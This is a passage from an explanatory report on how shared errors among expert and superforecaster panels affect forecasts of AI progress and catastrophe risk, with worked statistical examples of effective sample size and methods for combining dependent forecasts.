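Discussion barely narrowed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. By the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13 percent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

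Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants weighed evidence impartially. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI did make extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

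The format may have contributed to these results. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the earlier reasoning was forgotten. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex topics. The results are therefore better evidence about slow written exchanges than about argument in general.

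Forecasts of different dangers were highly correlated, which points to dependence within the groups. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This could come from a general outlook on how fragile civilization is, or from habits in using the scale, such as never answering below 1 percent. A panel recruited from people with the same outlook or habit would share any error it causes.

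The reciprocal scores also favored superforecasters, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, their skill at predicting one another reflects shared habits of judgment, not necessarily accuracy about AI. The short-term results don't settle which group to trust about 2100 either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups equally accurate overall.

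### Eight weeks between two camps

The organizers followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), 22 people spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. Of the eleven skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The eleven concerned participants were all subject experts, whom the institute found through the Effective Altruism community and staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

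At the start of the debate, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10 percent. At the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. The debate may have caused little of this small shift, because many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to a question this good would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

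The disagreement came from different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Scholars in other fields often keep their positions too. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

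The gap between the two camps' medians shows how wrong at least one of them must be, which the spread within one panel can't show. Suppose the true value is the probability that the available evidence best supports. The medians are almost 20 points apart, so at least one is wrong by about 10 points or more. Measured by ratio, at least one is wrong by a factor of about 13. Chance may account for part of the gap, since each camp had only eleven people. But averaging more people with the same outlook would probably not remove most of it.

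This disagreement doesn't show how divided AI experts are in general, because the organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly. It also doesn't show whether the two camps make the same errors. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent, so if one estimate is badly wrong, both are. The camps were also fairly close on whether AI would do severe harm, including mass death or great unhappiness, within the next thousand years. The median was 30 percent for skeptics and 40 percent for concerned participants.

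One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who would change their minds because their peers did are not judging independently. Following a well-informed colleague can be sensible, because the colleague's change of mind is evidence that something has happened, but if the colleague is mistaken, everyone who follows repeats the mistake.

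A panel with two camps can have a wide spread of answers and a low effective number of experts. Suppose 300 experts divide equally into two camps. Each camp has its own shared error, typically 10 points, and each expert has an individual error, also typically 10 points. If the two camps' errors are unrelated, the panel's average typically misses by 7.1 points and the panel is worth 4.0 independent experts. A panel of 20, also split equally, is worth 3.6. If both camps also share a further error of typically 10 points, the average of the 300 typically misses by 12.3 points and the effective number falls to 2.0.

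### How to count viewpoints

Even if nobody can observe the shared error, researchers could try to count how many different viewpoints a panel contains. They could group similar answers, compare the experts' arguments, or analyze the correlations between experts.

Grouping experts by their answers is easiest, but the groups depend on the scale. Suppose four experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent, and a researcher splits them into two groups at the widest gap. In percentage points, the widest gap separates the expert who said 20 from the other three. By ratio, it separates the expert who said 0.1, because 1 is ten times 0.1 while 20 is only four times 5. Experts can also give the same answer for different reasons. One may say 1 percent because they think powerful AI is far off, and another because they think it will be easy to control.

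Researchers can compare reasons by marking which arguments each written explanation contains. Hadshar sorted the arguments of the tournament's teams into six groups: whether advanced AI will arrive in time, how it could cause a catastrophe, whether it would have an incentive to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether its goals would conflict with ours, and whether people would give it power. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This helps researchers avoid counting two people as holding different viewpoints when they only define "catastrophe" differently.

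A count of arguments should also reflect how many people rely on each. If p is the share of experts who rely mainly on a given argument, one suitable measure is 1/Σp². When 10 of 20 experts rely on one argument, five on a second and five on a third, this measure is 2.7, compared with a simple count of 3.

Coding written explanations also has limitations. LEAP experts wrote 92 words per answer on average, and a quarter of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 47 percent of superforecasters' explanations. Longer explanations have room for more arguments, so superforecasters could appear to have more viewpoints only because they write more. People may also leave out assumptions they expect every reader to accept, which are the ones a whole panel is most likely to share.

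The correlations between experts allow a more mathematical count. A correlation matrix is a table with a row and a column for each expert, and each entry is the correlation between two experts. Its eigenvalues (λ) measure how much of the variation lies along each of several unrelated patterns, such as all experts being high together, or one half being high while the other half is low. The eigenvalues of n experts add up to n. A common measure of how many patterns matter is

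(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the judgments of all n experts are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the measure equals n. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is n, the others are zero, and the measure equals 1.

For 20 experts whose errors all correlate at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, and the other 19 are 0.5 each. All 20 eigenvalues sum to 20, and their squares sum to 110.25 + 4.75, or 115. The measure is therefore 20²/115, or about 3.5, but the effective number of experts is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

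The two figures differ because the eigenvalue measure counts every pattern in the errors, while the effective number depends only on the pattern in which all the experts err in the same direction. In the other 19 patterns, some experts are too high while others are too low, so these errors cancel out when the panel takes a simple average.

With equal correlations, the eigenvalue measure simplifies to

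n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ²],

which is the formula for the effective number with ρ² in place of ρ. At low correlations the difference is large. For 300 experts at a correlation of 0.2, the eigenvalue measure gives 23.1 and the effective number is 4.9. A report that presented the 23 as independent experts would greatly overstate the precision of the panel's average.

Squaring the correlations also discards their sign. If two experts' errors correlate at −0.5, one tends to be too high when the other is too low, and their average is as precise as that of four independent experts. The eigenvalue measure gives 1.6 effective experts, the same as for a correlation of +0.5.

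The measure also needs many questions. Eleven questions can produce at most ten eigenvalues above zero, so even 300 fully independent experts would seem to have no more than ten viewpoints. Until the questions resolve, researchers can only correlate forecasts, and those correlations reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error.

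## What do AI forecasts that have come due show about shared error?

Some AI forecasts have now come due, and their outcomes give the only direct view of a panel's shared error. Once the true values are known, researchers can check whether most panelists missed on the same side. They can also calculate how much of the panelists' average squared error remains after averaging:

R = squared error of the average / average squared error.

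If the errors are identical, R is 1. If n equally accurate experts have unrelated errors that center on zero, R is about 1/n. When both squared errors are themselves averages over many questions, the variance formula gives

ρ = (nR − 1) / (n − 1),

where ρ counts a constant bias as part of the correlation. The three experts who said 20, 30 and 40 when the truth was 50 have an R of 0.86, so averaging removed only 14 percent of their squared error.

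### The persuasion tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had resolved. On AI, participants had forecast scores on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level it reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

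| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better, averaging 25 percent to the superforecasters' 10 percent, but both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters were presumably more accurate on other subjects.

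Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Averaging the two medians gives $4.00, which is still $3.50 too low, and reduces the groups' average squared error by only 2 percent. If the two groups' errors had been unrelated and equally large, averaging would typically have reduced it by half. The medians for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air were 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes, and the outcome was 0.01, so averaging reduces the squared error by 9 percent.

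These two calculations use each group's median, which had already removed much of the individual error. They also use questions that the institute picked out as surprises. Across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, so participants must have had sizable individual errors as well. Yet even the median forecast did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

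The gain of one standard deviation measures how far the median forecast would rank above a typical participant. It can't be converted into R, because calculating R requires the squared errors.

### LEAP and the 2024 survey of researchers

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with Todd's own forecasts and those of LEAP's panelists, AI researchers and company leaders. One of the clearest misses was on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030, but AI scored 94 percent by September 2026.

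A best score can't fall, so that forecast is already at least 19 points too low. Murphy and colleagues report that about 23 percent of the experts had a middle forecast of 90 percent or more. The other three-quarters forecast too low, as did anyone who said between 90 and 94. If the experts' errors had been unrelated and centered on zero, only about half of them would have forecast too low.

LEAP's panelists also forecast the score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. That score rests on only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. Todd gives a higher figure, 53 percent by the end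 of 2025.

Forecasters had disagreed widely about this test, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60 percent by 2030, but the median forecast was still too low.

The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In its stricter version, the AI has to succeed 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest task AI would complete at that standard by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's median but below the other two, with more than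 seven months left in the year.

The largest miss comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem of the Millennium Prize type was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

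| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
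| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Open problem of the Millennium type | 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The table is weaker evidence of shared error than it appears, because only the forecast about work tasks had reached its deadline. When a question asks for the highest score by 2030, a high score in 2026 can show that a forecast was too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until 2030. So even if a panel's forecasts were too high as often as too low, only the low ones could be identified in the first few years. A fair count would use only questions that have reached their deadlines, as the scoring of the persuasion tournament mostly did.

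### Forecasts that were right or too high

Not all forecasters made the same mistake. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated the pace, and events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as it described. But it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 at only $38 billion, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

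Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. But it is fairly easy to predict little change in something that changes slowly. This is partly why a rule that always predicted no change did better than individual forecasters in the persuasion tournament.

Better evidence against a universal lean comes from a 2025 survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress. It recruited 421 forecasters, largely through its newsletter and posts on X. They were mostly junior, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to do every job would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

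| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
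| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, three were clearly too low and two were too high. A panel recruited from one part of the AI community thus forecast FrontierMath better than LEAP's more eminent experts did. In August 2025, Todd predicted a score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel predicted. AI reached 40 percent a year before that date.

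The newsletter's readers may have been accurate because they understood AI better, or because they were inclined to expect fast progress in a year when progress was fast. One year of results isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Within the survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

In December 2024, while the survey was under way, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 percent on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded what the median forecast before the announcement had predicted for a full year later. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. The early forecasters all lacked the same piece of information, and a larger panel would have lacked it too.

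For revenue, the survey gave all forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, as LEAP did for work hours. That figure was based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to the newer figure. If forecasters multiplied the starting figure by their expected growth, the outdated figure caused about $6 billion of their $14 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was actually about 4.8-fold.

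Forecasters in other fields do not seem to err so consistently in one direction. *The knowability of the future* analyzed about a million resolved prediction-market contracts and found that events happened about as often as the markets predicted. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the same study found systematic over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas, so good overall accuracy can conceal a consistent error in one field.

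### When a surprising event counts against a forecast

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution is consistent with that forecast, because about six in ten of a well-calibrated panel's 60 percent forecasts come true.

The early date is more of a problem for the panel. The median expert's 60 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2040, would have put only about 4 percent on the first year. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them giving more than an 81 percent chance and another quarter less than 30 percent. Even 81 percent, spread the same way, would have put only about 5 percent on the first year.

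Other forecasts of the same event were lower and were made closer to the date. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 percent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of one that year. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5 percent chance happen about one time in twenty. If someone else had said 50 percent, the solution would be ten times as likely under that forecast. That would be considerable evidence for the 50 percent forecast over the 5 percent one, but far from proof, especially since people remember surprises and forget the many unlikely events that didn't happen.

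Alexander adds that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, though some experts deny that anything has gone wrong. Repeated misses are stronger evidence than a single miss, but only if they are separate events.

### Ten misses may be one observation

Many of the misses depend on the pace of AI progress. A new model that reasons better usually scores higher at mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Revenue probably also depends partly on how capable the models are.

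The four AI results from the persuasion tournament show how much this matters. Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities were right. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023,

or about 1 in 32,000. If instead they all depended on the pace of progress, so that any pace fast enough for the Olympiad medal also produced the other three, the chance would be 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance is 1 in 500 with independent outcomes and 1 in 12 with a single driver. So the same four results could be nearly conclusive evidence that the experts' probabilities were too low, or fairly weak evidence.

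The effective-number formula applies to questions as well as experts. If a panel's errors on ten benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the ten count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent questions.

An estimate of ρ is also unreliable when the questions share a single driver. In the earlier large panel, a typical expert misses by 20 points and ρ is 0.2. The shared error is typically 8.9 points, but if it follows a normal curve, it exceeds 17.5 points about one time in twenty. If that happens on ten questions with the same driver, the panel misses all ten by about 17.5 points in the same direction. The estimate of ρ from the raw errors is then about 0.49 instead of 0.2, and the ordinary correlation, which leaves out a constant error, is near zero.

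Todd's explanation for the misses is consistent with a shared cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the slower and faster trends, and the faster one continued. Todd also admits misjudging how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a low score from 2 to 4 percent can later take it from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster who expects the same gain in points each time will guess too low on every such test.

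The misses still count as more than one observation. The tournament's participants forecast too low in 2022, before the faster trend began. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 and LEAP's experts in 2025 were also too low, even though both groups could have learned from earlier surprises. A lasting tendency to underestimate progress is therefore plausible, but the AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, which is a reason to doubt how far that tendency extends beyond these panels.

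### From test scores to catastrophe

A panel that underestimates AI's test scores has not necessarily underestimated its dangers. LEAP's panel forecast the risk of catastrophe separately for slow and rapid progress, and together these forecasts implied an overall risk of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percent by 2030. If the panel was wrong only about the pace, and rapid progress was certain, the figure would rise to 1 percent. The true risk could be much higher than that only if the experts were also wrong about what rapid progress leads to, which benchmark results don't test.

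In the persuasion tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Picking out the most accurate forecasters therefore would not have settled whether the pessimists or the optimists were right.

Despite recent progress in AI, LEAP's panelists changed their view of its overall importance only slightly on average. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among panelists who answered both times, 15 percent raised their rating by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. These answers predate the Navier–Stokes solution.

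Forecasts about society may also fail in different ways from forecasts about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that predicted the course of AI year by year. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves, largely held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so a good record of forecasting capabilities is becoming less useful.

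One resolved question was more directly about danger. The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI attributes the low forecast mainly to forecasters underestimating how much AI could help people without expertise. But the question was about a company's risk rating, and the link between that rating and an attack that kills many people remains untested.

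Waiting for more forecasts to come due will not help much in detecting shared error about catastrophe. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes a world with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year. Until a disaster happens, which takes fifty years on average, forecasters who say 2 percent have a worse record than those who say almost zero, even though 2 percent is correct. A panel whose members all believed disaster was impossible would therefore appear highly accurate for decades.

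### What it would take to measure ρ

To estimate ρ for an AI panel, researchers would need each member's forecasts on the same set of resolved questions, because published medians don't show individual errors. They would then have to put the errors on a common scale, since dollars, hours and percentages can't be averaged together. They could divide each error by a typical miss on that kind of question, or record only whether the forecast was too high or too low, as Kallen and Cooke did. They should also report the result with and without any constant bias.

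Measuring shared error would require, above all, many questions with different drivers. If shared errors are normal and center on zero, an estimate of their variance from q unrelated questions is typically off by √(2/q) of the true value, which is 50 percent with eight questions, 23 percent with 38 and 10 percent with 200. The tournament's 38 resolved questions cover several subjects, and those on AI probably contain only a few independent surprises. A ρ calculated from all 38 would describe forecasting about technology and security in general more than forecasting about AI.

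Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a human panel on AI. Research on forecasting by language models long had the same gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) observes that earlier studies measured the models' accuracy but not how strongly their errors correlate. The Forecasting Research Institute already has the individual forecasts and outcomes needed for a first attempt using the persuasion tournament. It could start by calculating R for random groups of 5, 20 and 80 participants, separately for AI and for the other subjects. The next large batch of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030.

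## Can a better way of combining forecasts correct for shared information?

Suppose that five experts all start from a 5 percent chance of some AI disaster, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each then finds evidence that triples the odds to 3 to 19, so each reports 13.6 percent. If they all found the same evidence, the right combined answer is also 13.6 percent, since a document doesn't become stronger when five people read it. If two experts have separate evidence, the odds should triple twice, to 9 to 19, and the right answer is 32 percent. If all five do, the odds should triple five times, to 243 to 19, and the right answer is 93 percent. (Two experts' evidence is separate if, once the truth is fixed, one expert's evidence doesn't help to predict the other's.)

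The reports are identical in every case, and so are their mean and median. The right formula therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the reports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that pooling methods roughly average the experts' evidence, though adding it up would make more sense when the evidence hardly overlaps. Averaging gives full weight to evidence that every expert has, but a fifth of the proper weight to evidence that only one expert in five has.

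### Counting shared evidence once

If the strength of the experts' evidence follows normal curves and every pair has the same correlation, the right answer is

combined odds = starting odds × Lᵐ.

L is the factor by which a typical expert's evidence multiplies the odds, and m is the effective number of experts, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Here ρ is the correlation between experts' evidence once the truth is fixed. For experts who start from 5 percent and all report 13.6 percent, the formula gives these answers:

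| Correlation of evidence | 5 experts | 20 experts | 300 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 73% | 99% | 99.96% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 53% | 84% | 92% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 25% | 30% | 32% |

With this correction, a wrong value of ρ changes the estimate itself, whereas with a simple mean it only misstates the precision. With 300 experts, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from one in three to near certainty, depending on ρ. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, also found the combined result quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

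The direction of the shared evidence also matters. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision maker should combine opinions that are dependent because the experts share information, and reports that the effects can be surprising. An invented example suggests why. To combine two experts, one multiplies the factors by which each changed the odds, then divides by the factor from their shared evidence so that it counts only once. Suppose the shared evidence doubles the odds and each expert's private evidence multiplies them by 1.5. Each expert has then tripled the odds, and together they should multiply them by 3 × 3 / 2, or 4.5, which raises a starting probability of 5 percent to 19 percent.

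Now suppose the shared evidence is reassuring and halves the odds. If each expert still reports 13.6 percent, each must have private evidence that multiplies the odds by six. The combined factor is 3 × 3 / 0.5, or 18, so the correct combined forecast is 49 percent, which is higher than the 32 percent for two experts who share no evidence.

### Pushing the average outward

The simplest correction is extremizing, which means averaging the forecasts and then moving the average closer to 0% or 100% to make up for the private evidence that averaging dilutes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes averaging the logarithms of the odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. It also cites studies in which extremizing improved real forecasts.

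Extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, does harm when experts share most of their evidence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which someone draws a coin from a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each reports a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 4/5, so extremizing helps. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 2/3, and extremizing makes the forecast overconfident. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, probably because the members are well informed and have already pooled what they know.

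Extremizing can also push the average in the wrong direction. Forecasters usually extremize toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, but *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) explains that the average should move away from the prior, meaning the probability the experts held before they saw their evidence. The two rules agree in the coin example, where the prior is 1/2, but not in the opening example. There, squaring the odds, which is one way to push a forecast toward the nearer extreme, turns 3 to 19 into 9 to 361, or 2.4 percent. That is below the 5 percent everyone started from, even though every expert found evidence of greater danger.

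Experts don't agree on a prior for AI catastrophe. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly because they started from different assumptions. Suppose two experts with separate evidence both report 5 percent. The right combined answer is 22 percent if they both started from 1 percent, but 2.4 percent if they both started from 10 percent. A researcher who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether to raise the panel's figure or lower it.

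### Inferring the overlap from the forecasts

Satopää and colleagues replace the arbitrary push with a model of what evidence each forecaster has seen. The model assumes a pool of many small pieces of evidence, some for an event and some against it. The event happens if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against. Each forecaster sees the total of one part of the pool and gives the probability that follows from it. In the simplest version, every forecaster sees the same share of the pool, δ, and any two forecasters share the same proportion of their evidence, λ.

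To combine the forecasts, one first converts each probability into a score on a normal curve, which is 0 for 50 percent and about 0.25 for 60 percent. One then multiplies the average score by

γ√[(1 − δ) / (1 − γδ)], where γ = n / [1 + (n − 1)λ],

and converts the result back into a probability. The expression for γ is the formula for the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the error correlation. If five forecasters each see a tenth of the pool and their average is 60 percent, the combined forecast stays at 60 percent when they all have the same evidence. It rises to 67 percent when any two share half of theirs, and to 96 percent when they share none.

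Satopää and colleagues tried the model on forecasts by 44 superforecasters about 123 world events, such as whether France would withdraw troops from Mali by a certain date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The simple mean scored 0.132, an average of the log odds scored 0.128, and the model scored 0.123, about 7 percent lower than the simple mean. They present this as a demonstration, not a thorough evaluation.

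The model needs no resolved questions, because it estimates δ and λ from the forecasts of a single event. It treats forecasts far from 50 percent as a sign of good information, and similar forecasts as a sign of overlap. Both signs could be misleading for AI risk. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent may have studied the subject for years or may give a tiny number to any unfamiliar disaster. If five experts all report 13.6 percent, the model treats their evidence as identical and leaves the figure unchanged, even if their evidence is separate and the right answer is 93 percent. The model also assumes a prior of 50 percent, so it would push most forecasts of catastrophe toward zero.

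Researchers can estimate the overlap better from forecasts of many events. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) shows that the covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much information they share, provided that the forecasts are calibrated. LEAP's panelists have answered enough questions for researchers to calculate these covariances without waiting for outcomes. But checking calibration requires outcomes, and a panel that consistently underestimates AI progress isn't calibrated.

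### Asking experts what the others will answer

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll correct for shared information with a method they call pivoting. They ask each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average estimate of everyone else. Shared evidence affects the guesses more than it affects the estimates, so the gap between the two indicates how far, and in which direction, private evidence has moved people.

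In an invented example, a well-known report suggests that AI will assist 20 percent of work hours in some future year, but the true figure will be 50 percent. Each expert combines the report with private evidence from one industry, giving the two equal weight. The private figures vary but average 50 percent, so the experts' average estimate is 35 percent.

Each expert knows that the others have also read the report but doesn't know what they have seen in their own industries. Each expert's best guess is that the others' private evidence centers on the expert's own estimate, which is 35 on average. The average guess about the others is therefore halfway between 20 and 35, or 27.5. Because the estimates average 7.5 points higher than the guesses, the private evidence must point upward, and the panel's average should move up.

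With f for the average estimate and g for the average guess about others, the general formula is

pivoted estimate = f + k(f − g).

The best value of k is 1/(pw), where p is the share of experts who have private evidence and w is the weight they give it. In the example, p is 1 and w is 1/2, so k is 2 and the pivoted estimate is 35 + 2 × 7.5 = 50. In practice, nobody knows p or w. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" sets k at 1, the smallest value the formula allows, which gives 42.5 in the example.

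In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) argues for k = 2. If a large panel's members answer as the model assumes, this is the strongest correction whose expected squared error is no larger than the simple mean's, whatever p and w are. Rilling compared it with the mean and five other methods on data from twelve experiments. It had a lower error than the mean in all twelve and the lowest error of any method in eight. The best k, which researchers can calculate only once they know the true values, was above 2 in nine experiments and above 5 in six, so even k = 2 usually corrected too little.

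The pivot helped more on some tasks than others. It reduced the typical error by 27 percent when people estimated the bias of coins and some had seen extra flips of their own, by 9 percent for calories in pictured meals, and by 13 percent for grocery prices. The only forecasts of future events were for college basketball games, where the reduction was less than 1 percent in one round of the tournament and a statistically insignificant 3 percent in another.

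One of the coin experiments resembles an AI panel more closely because the better-informed people all saw the same extra flips, much as specialists may all have read the same technical papers. Rilling's guarantee doesn't apply to this case. The pivot reduced the error by 8 percent, but again the reduction was not statistically significant.

Pivoting also works better for probabilities near 50 percent than for rare events. In Palley and Soll's experiments, the minimal pivot worked best for coins that landed heads about half the time and less well for coins that almost always or almost never landed heads. When probabilities are small, the formula can give a negative answer. For example, if a panel's average forecast of catastrophe is 1 percent and its members guess that the others will average 3 percent, k = 2 gives −3 percent. Rilling replaces negative probabilities with zero, which here would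 mean that catastrophe is impossible.

The "surprisingly popular" method of Prelec and colleagues uses the same two questions when there is a fixed list of answers. Suppose a researcher asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect to be outvoted. If 35 percent say no and the crowd predicted only 25 percent, "no" is more popular than expected, so the method picks it over the majority's answer. Pivoting, which relies on the same kind of predictions, reduced the typical error by 8 to 25 percent on the five sets of two-answer trivia questions in Rilling's data.

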